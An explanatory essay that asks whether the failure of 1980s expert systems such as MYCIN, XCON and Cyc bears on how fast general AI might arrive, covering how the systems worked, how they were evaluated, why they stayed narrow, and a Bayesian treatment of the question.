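# Are Expert Systems and Narrow AI Evidence About the Pace of Progress Toward General Intelligence?

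## How could earlier AI systems be evidence about the pace of progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as understanding a sentence, diagnosing an illness or playing chess. Its name comes from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the seventy years since then, researchers, companies and governments have more than once expected far more from AI than it delivered. The best-known case is the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to problems in one field. By the end of that decade, investors had lost interest, and no expert system had come close to general intelligence.

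A much larger boom is now under way, based on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some of their developers say that general intelligence is close or already here. Doubters often reply by pointing to the 1980s. Whether this is a good reply depends on what an old program's failure can be evidence of, and how strong that evidence is.

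### The basic terms

A narrow AI is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical sign of narrowness: after a small change in context or specification, someone usually has to reprogram the system before it works well again.

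Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, treat breadth and skill as separate axes of a table. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference: pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In the table's narrow column, simple rule-based programs of the early 1970s are at the bottom, while the chess machine Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are near the top, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, is in the general column at the lowest level of AI, roughly that of an unskilled person, so it ranks below Deep Blue in skill despite being broader.

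*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses a graded scale, with a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks at the top. If generality comes in degrees, an expert system is a low point on the same scale as today's models, and it makes some sense to draw a trend line through both. It is much less clear what such a line would measure if the two differ in kind.

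Definitions of AGI also differ in how much they require. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a remark that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though both got zero on storing new long-term memories. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. He named no test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that no generally accepted one exists. A forecast of "general AI within 20 years" therefore means little unless the forecaster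 specifies a threshold, since by some thresholds general AI already exists.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to problems in one field. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives the examples of R1, which configured minicomputers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment, and MYCIN, which diagnosed illnesses. The builders kept the rules separate from the program that applied them.

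An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it fall sharply. People were already using the phrase at the height of the expert-systems boom. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case that he did not think very likely: every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

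### From Dartmouth to large language models

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the field's founders McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer. Most of the dates below come from Senator and from IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

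| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop meets. |
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt tells the *New York Times* that his perceptron, the first artificial neural network (a web of simple units that learns from examples), will think as the human brain does. |
| Mid-1970s to 1980 | First AI winter. |
| 1980s | Expert systems boom. |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | Second AI winter. |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. |
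| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats a champion at the board game Go. |
| 2017 | Researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind large language models. |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
| 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and some industry leaders say that AGI has arrived. |

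The last row is far from settled, but the recent results are substantial. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks within days, and the main ones succeeded, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in such claims, said in December that progress had accelerated sharply during the year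 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

### Three lessons that people run together

Someone who brings up the 1980s may be arguing that general AI is very hard to build, that people who forecast it are unreliable, or that investment in AI rises and falls with little regard to what the systems can do. An event can support one of these claims without making the others more or less likely.

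The expert-systems bust is evidence that general AI is hard only if people in that business were trying to build it, and it is doubtful that many were. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful programs with narrow purposes, though he admitted that the evidence is mixed. If he is right, the bust shows that hand-written rules made a worse business than investors had hoped, but not that general intelligence is a long way off.

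Better evidence of difficulty comes from the general problem-solving systems that researchers tried to build before expert systems. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the field turned from these systems to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because the general ones were "very hard" to build. The main exception is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as rules. By 2017 it had 24.5 million rules and, in IEEE Spectrum's judgement, was still nowhere near general intelligence. This is evidence that general intelligence is hard to reach, at least by writing rules.

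The record of forecasts should be judged separately from the record of the systems themselves. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He was wrong about the timing, which gives no reason to think the task impossible. The bust of the 1980s adds little to the case against forecasters of general AI, because there were so few forecasts for it to refute. The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from growth in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. He cautions that the collection is not very diverse and may be badly biased, so three may be an undercount, but it is still hard to find many experts in the 1980s who promised general AI.

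At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described how funding for AI might collapse. Large firms would set up AI groups and staff them with people who had little training in the subject. The groups would disappoint, and the firms' presidents would complain to senior people in government. Schank added that AI might still be able to deliver, but years later than anyone expected. Such a collapse would reflect the buyers' impatience as much as the limits of the technology.

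The second AI winter fits this description in part. Senator dates the first appearance of statistical learning outside research labs to those years. The cheap desktop computers that undercut the expert-systems market later gave neural-network researchers computing power they had lacked, so one cause of the bust was also a cause of the next advance. There may be a recent parallel in *AI #196*, where thezvi mentions a steep market fall in the same few weeks of late 2026 as the Riemann proof, though this is one commentator's newsletter and markets fall for many reasons.

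The three lessons are still related. Money pays for computers and researchers, so a collapse in funding can slow research. The bust would then be a cause of slow progress rather than a sign that the problem was harder than people had believed.

### How much can one bust count?

Suppose someone has kept all this apart and wants to know how far the bust of the 1980s should change their estimate for general AI now. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, then says:

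odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Before considering the 1980s bust, a person thinks there is a 30% chance of general AI within the next 20 years and a 70% chance that it takes longer or never comes. They judge that the bust had an 80% chance of happening if general AI will arrive within 20 years, and a 90% chance if it won't.

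Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, and general AI arrives within 20 years in 300 of them. The bust happened in 240 of those 300 (0.8 × 300) and in 630 of the other 700 (0.9 × 700). Since the bust happened in our world, we can rule out the 130 worlds without it, which leaves 870. General AI arrives within 20 years in 240 of those, or 27.6%, so the bust lowers the estimate from 30% to about 28%. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 0.8/0.9 gives the same result, about 0.38 to 1.

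It would be a mistake to think that the bust counts for little here because it was so probable. Had the two probabilities been 0.08 and 0.09, the bust would have been a great surprise on either hypothesis, and the answer would still be 28%. Only the ratio matters. Further invented numbers show how different the two probabilities have to be before the bust does much work:

| Probability of the bust if general AI arrives within 20 years | Probability of the bust if it does not | 30% becomes |
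|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |

To halve the 30%, a person would have to think the bust less than half as likely if general AI is coming by the 2040s as if it isn't. So anyone who treats the bust as strong evidence has to argue that the expert-systems business of the 1980s would probably have thrived if general AI were coming by the 2040s, which is a rather odd claim. The troubles that Senator lists include unreliable answers at the edge of what the rules covered, the cost of maintaining the rules, and specialised machines that cheaper general-purpose ones overtook. All of these could happen sixty years before general AI arrives as easily as two hundred years before.

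The two probabilities could differ somewhat. Perhaps intelligence is simpler in the worlds where general AI comes soon, and in some of those worlds even hand-written rules would have achieved more than they did. Someone who finds this plausible should set the first probability a little below the second, but it is hard to see what would justify setting it at 0.1.

Almost everyone who forecasts AI knows about the AI winters, so the 30% may already reflect them. In that case, applying the ratio would count the same bust twice. The bust is also separate evidence from the absence of general AI after decades of trying, which has its own likelihood ratio and could well be stronger evidence.

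People who look at this history give three main answers. Some think today's progress will probably stall too, because AI has disappointed after every earlier wave of high hopes. Others think the old programs worked so differently from large language models that their failure is almost no evidence of what comes next. A third group thinks the history is reason to lower a confident forecast somewhat, but not enough to settle the question.

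## How did expert systems work, and how well did they perform?

An expert system has a knowledge base of rules and facts, and an inference engine, the program that applies them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, gives the general form of a rule: if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C. The engine works the same way whatever A, B and C are about, so the builders could add or correct medical rules without rewriting the engine.

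In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, an expert system to advise doctors on which antibiotics to use. The group published a complete session with it, which shows how such a program got from a patient's details to a prescription.

### A consultation with MYCIN

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* concerns a real patient at Stanford, though MYCIN played no part in his treatment. He was 34 and had symptoms and signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The laboratory had not yet identified the organism responsible, so whoever chose his drugs had to guess which organisms were likely.

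Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that MYCIN began each session with the goal of applying a single rule, number 092. The rule says, roughly, that if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, then it should list the drugs likely to work and pick the best. To find out whether any organism needed treatment, the program looked up the relevant rules. One was rule 090, under which an organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program then had to determine whether the organism was significant, for which it had five more rules. Under one of them, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

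This procedure is called backward chaining, because the engine works back from a conclusion to the facts that would establish it. MYCIN asked for laboratory results as soon as it needed them. On matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first and asked the doctor only if they gave no answer. The builders made an exception for a few standard questions, which the program always asked at the start, because doctors were annoyed when it did not begin with the basics.

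The session in the typescript ran to 43 questions. The thirty-fifth was whether the patient had caught his meningitis in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, number 545. In plain English, the rule is:

> **If** the patient has meningitis, and the stained sample showed no organisms, and the infection is bacterial, and he has had no neurosurgery, and he is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital,
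>
> **then** there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (strength 0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5) or one of two other bacteria.

The program had already established the first five conditions and lacked only the sixth. The user then typed HOW to ask how the program had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and got a list of seven rules. The user typed HOW again to ask about the patient's age, and the program replied that the user had given it as 34. After these two queries, the user answered yes to question 35.

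MYCIN's reasoning can be traced back from its conclusion. It chose drugs to cover *E. coli* because rule 545 and one other rule indicated that organism. Rule 545 applied because the infection was bacterial and the patient had caught it in hospital. MYCIN inferred the first fact from other rules, and the user typed in the second.

MYCIN identified four kinds of bacteria that treatment should cover. It prompted the user for the patient's allergies, kidney function and weight, then recommended ampicillin with gentamicin. It calculated the gentamicin dose at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, based on the patient's weight of 70 kilograms. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it recommended penicillin with gentamicin instead.

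### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor (CF) to each conclusion. CFs ranged from −1 (the evidence has effectively disproved the hypothesis) to +1 (the hypothesis is known to be true). Zero meant that there was no evidence or that the evidence was evenly balanced. The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its strength.

When a rule applied, the engine calculated the certainty of the conclusion by multiplying the rule's strength by the certainty of its weakest condition. In Shortliffe's example, a rule of strength 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The engine ignored a rule if any of its conditions had a certainty of 0.2 or less.

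Often several rules supported the same hypothesis. For two positive factors, MYCIN used this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5. The combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule takes the hypothesis 60% of the way from no evidence to certainty, and the second covers half of the remaining distance. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

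In a real case from the typescript, the factor for *E. coli* was 0.74 after rule 545. This was just under the rule's own strength of 0.75, presumably because at least one of its conditions was not quite certain. The second rule raised the factor to 0.93, which is what the formula gives if that rule contributed about 0.73.

The formula assumes that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't help us predict the other. If both rules in the example above are responding to the same abnormal blood test, the formula still gives 0.8, although the doctor has learned only one thing, which justifies a factor of 0.6 at most. The error can be much larger. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, which may be reasonable for ten unrelated clues but is far too high for one weak clue counted ten times.

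A rule writer could avoid double counting by putting related findings into a single rule, but only if someone noticed that they were related. Shortliffe had devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, but he and Heckerman later described the method's theoretical and practical limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They recommend belief networks, which are similar but based on probability theory, and argue that they overcome many of these limitations.

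### DENDRAL and XCON

MYCIN's method suited a problem where the possible answers were known in advance and the program had to gather evidence for each. Other expert systems used different methods.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, an older system, at Stanford in the mid-1960s. Newell writes in his *Foreword* to the book on MYCIN that their laboratory regarded DENDRAL as the original expert system. Its task was to work out the structure of an unknown organic compound. The chemist supplied the compound's formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element in a molecule but not how they are joined. The chemist also supplied data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments with high-energy electrons.

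Even a modest chemical formula can fit a very large number of structures. DENDRAL generated candidate molecules that matched the formula, using chemical knowledge to leave out the implausible ones. It then predicted how each candidate would break up in the spectrometer and compared the prediction with the actual data. DENDRAL could propose a structure that nobody had entered, unlike MYCIN, which chose among organisms that its builders had listed. But DENDRAL could only join atoms in ways its chemical rules allowed.

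John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called XCON, to turn a customer's order for a VAX computer into a configuration that the factory could build. R1 used forward chaining, in which the engine starts from what is known and applies whichever rules fit. Each conclusion changes the situation so that further rules apply, until the job is done. To take an invented example, if an order includes more disk drives than the cabinet can hold, one rule might add a second cabinet, and another might then add the cable to connect it.

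The direction of reasoning depends on the task. A doctor seldom has all the relevant facts at the start, and tests take time, so it makes sense to ask only for facts that bear on a hypothesis still under consideration. With a computer order, most of the facts are on the order form, and the program needs to produce one workable configuration.

### Tests against doctors

MYCIN's best-known test appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. The judges in an earlier trial had known which advice came from the computer, a weakness that Yu, Fagan and colleagues wanted to avoid in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous forms.

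The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

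| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
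| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The results suggest that MYCIN was about as good as a Stanford specialist at this task. It came first, but its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.01), but the student's poor performance may explain that.

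MYCIN performed at the level of a specialist but scored only 65%, in large part because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four preferred to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight.

The case of tuberculous meningitis shows an advantage of such a program. Five of the human prescribers gave no drugs or drugs that would not have worked against it. One clue, easy to overlook, was that the patient had had a headache for a week before he came to hospital. Once a rule covers such a clue, the program checks for it every time. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's own doctors had also missed nothing, but they had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have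 been enough.

Yu and colleagues regard the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Victor Yu, who led the study, also wrote several of MYCIN's meningitis rules, including number 545, according to the typescript. The blind ratings protect the result from the most obvious bias, but an evaluation by outsiders would have been stronger evidence.

INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered a much wider field, all of internal medicine. In 1982 its builders, Miller, Pople and Myers, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* its results on 19 hard cases the journal had published. It performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print, and its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. The two studies set different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

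### Use outside the laboratory

Despite the good results, doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. The program was ready for a clinical trial, which would have taken little extra work, but they expected doctors to reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

A doctor using MYCIN would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, but MYCIN was not connected to them. When its own computer was busy, a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour. Most doctors were also content with how they already chose antibiotics.

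Part of the trouble came from the builders' choice of backward chaining. They chose it largely so that MYCIN would not have to understand ordinary English, since it could ask questions that doctors could answer in a word or two. But a doctor who knew something crucial had to wait for the program to ask about it. A visiting researcher tried to add a way for doctors to volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

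The builders also admit that they had their own reasons for stopping active work on MYCIN by late 1978. The two physicians who had supplied much of the medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in new designs. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's advice out of date.

Their next program, ONCOCIN, did reach the clinic. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes per session at the terminal, which replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. This suggests that MYCIN's failure to reach patients is weak evidence about the quality of its rules. But Senator concludes from medical expert systems that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job,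 so even a program that did it perfectly would save doctors little work.

XCON, by contrast, was used in a business for years, but its performance was measured less carefully. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that almost every textbook or magazine account of expert systems credited XCON with cutting months from the delivery time of a VAX. By its own estimate, DEC saved more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system together. That figure doesn't show how XCON compared with a skilled human configurer, the sort of question the meningitis study was designed to answer.

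Both programs were small. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and XCON's first release had 480. Feigenbaum claimed, and still maintains, that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a skilled professional. The 1979 results support him on the choice of drugs for meningitis. But MYCIN's rules dealt only with the decisions that remained after people had examined the patient, decided which findings were worth recording and recognised that the problem might be an infection.

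## Why did expert systems not grow into general ones?

People tried two obvious ways to make a program like MYCIN broader. One was to load its engine with rules from another field, and the other was to keep adding rules to a single knowledge base until it covered almost everything.

### A new field for the same engine

MYCIN's builders took out the medical rules and kept the engine, which they called EMYCIN. Communications of the ACM describes it as a shell that could be loaded with rules from other fields. The engine worked the same way whether the rules concerned bacteria or bridges. The group also wrote GUIDON, a tutoring program designed to teach from any knowledge base in EMYCIN's format.

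But the shell contained no rules. Someone who wanted an adviser on bridges could use none of MYCIN's almost 500 rules about infections and had to write new ones, which would be no help in building an adviser on tax. Covering ten fields would take roughly ten times the labour and produce ten programs, each limited to its own field. A doctor who retrains as an engineer also has a lot to learn, but she can reuse what she knows about the everyday world, such as that objects fall when nothing holds them up.

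### Brittleness

Brittleness is abrupt failure when a problem falls at or beyond the edge of what a system was built for. *Common Sense Reasoning* discusses a program with many handcrafted rules about skin diseases, which are useful only for patients. Suppose someone gives such a program a description of a car with reddish-brown spots. Unless its builders thought to include a rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases, it will look for a disease that causes reddish-brown spots, and it may well find one even if every rule it applies is correct.

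Once the builders had seen a mistake, they could add the missing rule, but that wouldn't help with the next case they had not thought of. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) defines this as brittleness on problems that the builders did not foresee. The program also gives no warning when it meets such a problem, because it has no information about where its competence ends.

In ordinary use, an expert system's lack of common sense mattered less than it might seem, because the people around it supplied their own. For example, a dermatologist would not ask the program about a car. A general system would need to have common sense itself.

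### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Builders might have dealt with brittleness by adding many more rules, but rules took a lot of work to write because specialists often could not say what they knew. The usual method, according to Communications of the ACM, was for a "knowledge engineer" to interview the specialist, draft some rules and run them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the rules that had led to the error and asked the specialist what should change.

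XCON is a well-documented case. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, recounts that John McDermott began work in December 1978 with a set of manuals and brief tutoring from DEC's specialists. The resulting program handled simple orders but failed on complex ones, because the specialists had explained the central cases and left out the exceptions, which they could not list on demand. They could, however, see what was wrong when shown a faulty diagram, so McDermott needed a program that made mistakes before he could find out many of the rules.

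In late 1979, six specialists checked the program's output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found errors, the developers changed the rules, and the program configured the same orders again. All this work was for one task, fitting together the parts of a computer. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical system had about 90 parts.

Better tools made the work somewhat easier. *Advanced Information Systems*, a set of university notes, says that MYCIN's rules were hard to set up and its errors hard to trace, so its builders added a second program, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors find and amend the rules responsible. But a person still had to notice that the advice was wrong and know what it should have been.

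### Maintenance

Rules also go out of date. Even if DEC had captured everything its specialists knew in 1980, much of it would have been wrong within a few years, because the company kept changing its products.

Three sources together show how XCON grew. KubeDojo draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and John McDermott. Polit, who worked at DEC, describes the system in *R1 And Beyond*. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the figure for XCON's seventh year.

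| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980 (delivery to DEC) | 750 | Polit |
| End of 1980 | 850 | KubeDojo |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Communications of the ACM gives 480 rules for the first release, while Polit gives 750. The lower figure may count only the configuration rules, not those that controlled the order of the work.

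Between April 1979 and November 1983, the number of rules grew about thirteenfold. The added rules let the program configure every system DEC sold in significant volume, instead of only the VAX-11/780. This was very valuable to DEC, but the new rules were still about DEC's computers.

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year by 1987. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Wright (1993) reports a similar estimate from DEC, that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. Wright calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. One reason is that a rule can look right by itself and still cause errors in combination with others, because it fires in a situation its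 author did not foresee. The number of combinations to consider grows as rules are added.

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) observes that the programming methods behind the early programs suited a small knowledge base that did not need frequent changes. XCON's knowledge base was large and needed frequent changes, and DEC had begun rewriting the program in a new language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain.

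DEC also had trouble finding people to do the work. Its first maintainers were mostly engineers with no background in AI, and Polit recalls that they needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The company then adopted a related system, XSEL, which helped sales staff put together an order. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train others. According to Communications of the ACM, 59 technical staff were maintaining the rules and infrastructure of DEC's internal expert systems by 1989.

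XCON probably still saved DEC more than its maintenance cost. If each of the 59 cost DEC $100,000 a year (an invented figure), the total was about $6 million, far below the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure, $25 million a year for XCON, which had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. But with so much maintenance, a system of this kind paid only where a company had a valuable decision to make thousands of times a year, and few decisions are both that valuable and that frequent.

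### What happened to the commercial systems

Most firms did not have orders like DEC's. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to follow up a subset of the first-wave commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that the failed systems had mostly met their technical and economic objectives. The more important reasons for their failure were that users didn't accept them, the developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

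This counts against the idea that the abandoned programs simply didn't work. But two of Gill's managerial reasons, losing the developers and mishandling the handover, look a lot like the maintenance problem described from a manager's point of view. If a program needs constant changes by someone who understands how its rules interact, that person's resignation can lead to its abandonment even if it was meeting all its objectives. Gill's figure of one third may also be too optimistic for expert systems in general, since projects that collapsed before 1987 were unlikely to be in the catalogue.

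Defenders of expert systems also reply that many of the ideas survived in ordinary software and people merely stopped calling them AI. This reply has some merit. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry recollection, recounts that IntelliCorp, which sold a tool for building expert systems, later switched to object-oriented programming, a standard way of organising software. The author thinks the new business suited IntelliCorp's technology better. Communications of the ACM also notes a strong parallel between object-oriented programming and frames, a 1970s AI technique for storing knowledge about types of things.

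The work of the 1980s did produce useful software, but a set of rules inside a company's billing software is as narrow as XCON was. Its usefulness gives no reason to think that expert systems were becoming general.

### Cyc

All of these systems were small and specialised. A program with thousands of times more knowledge, covering everyday life instead of one profession, might have been different in kind. Douglas Lenat believed so, and he tried to build one from 1984 until his death in 2023.

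The theory grew out of two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM, from the mid-1970s, explored elementary mathematics with about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. It arrived at concepts such as prime numbers, then stopped making discoveries. Lenat thought it had used up its rules, so he designed its successor, EURISKO, to invent new ones. EURISKO helped him win a fleet-design tournament in 1981, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Eventually EURISKO stopped making discoveries too. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck like this because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of common sense, and that a program would need the same.

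Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a program could not acquire its stock of common sense by reading, because reading already requires common sense. He gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence". Here "they" are the police, but if the sentence ends with "advocated violence", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, because learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows.

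Lenat's solution was to have people write the first million or so pieces of common sense by hand. He expected that to be enough for Cyc to acquire the rest by reading and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s.

One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is false during heart surgery, so Cyc treats such an assertion as true only by default and only in certain contexts, each with its own assumptions. Lenat had at first put all the assertions into one large pool, but he abandoned that approach. He also dropped the certainty factors that expert systems had used, after finding that dozens of people could not keep made-up numbers consistent across hundreds of thousands of rules. Communications of the ACM attributes Cyc's disappointing results partly to its being impossible to build a single consistent knowledge base. That explanation seems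 doubtful, because by 1995 Lenat was relying on many small knowledge bases that could contradict each other.

Lenat was unusually willing to put dates on his expectations. In 1985 he and his colleagues planned their work for the coming decade. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support learning and reading, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. He also said that he and Mary Shepherd had known from the start that they had little chance of success.

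By 1995 people had written the million assertions by hand, more or less on schedule, but the expected result did not follow. Most predictions about AI can't be tested this neatly, because when they fail, someone can say that nobody did the necessary work.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's commercial launch. In one trial, the program spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed that they had sat side by side several years earlier. This is a real use of common sense, but the staff still interviewed specialists and went through documents to prepare Cyc for each new customer, much as McDermott had done at DEC in 1978. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertises that a large team had spent 35 years "painstakingly identifying"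 rules and formalising them, work that should have ended in the 1990s if the theory had been right.

### What Cyc cost

A 2025 essay by Yuxi Liu, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), gives the fullest figures. Drawing on extensive archival research, Liu puts Cyc at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

Accounts differ on what the figure of 2,000 person-years for Cyc represents. According to Communications of the ACM, it was Lenat's advance estimate of the work required, in the middle of a range of 1,000 to 3,000 that he and others, including Marvin Minsky and Edward Feigenbaum, had roughly worked out at a meeting at Stanford in 1983. Liu gives it as the labour the project actually used. If both are right, Cyc received about as much labour as its founder had estimated it would need.

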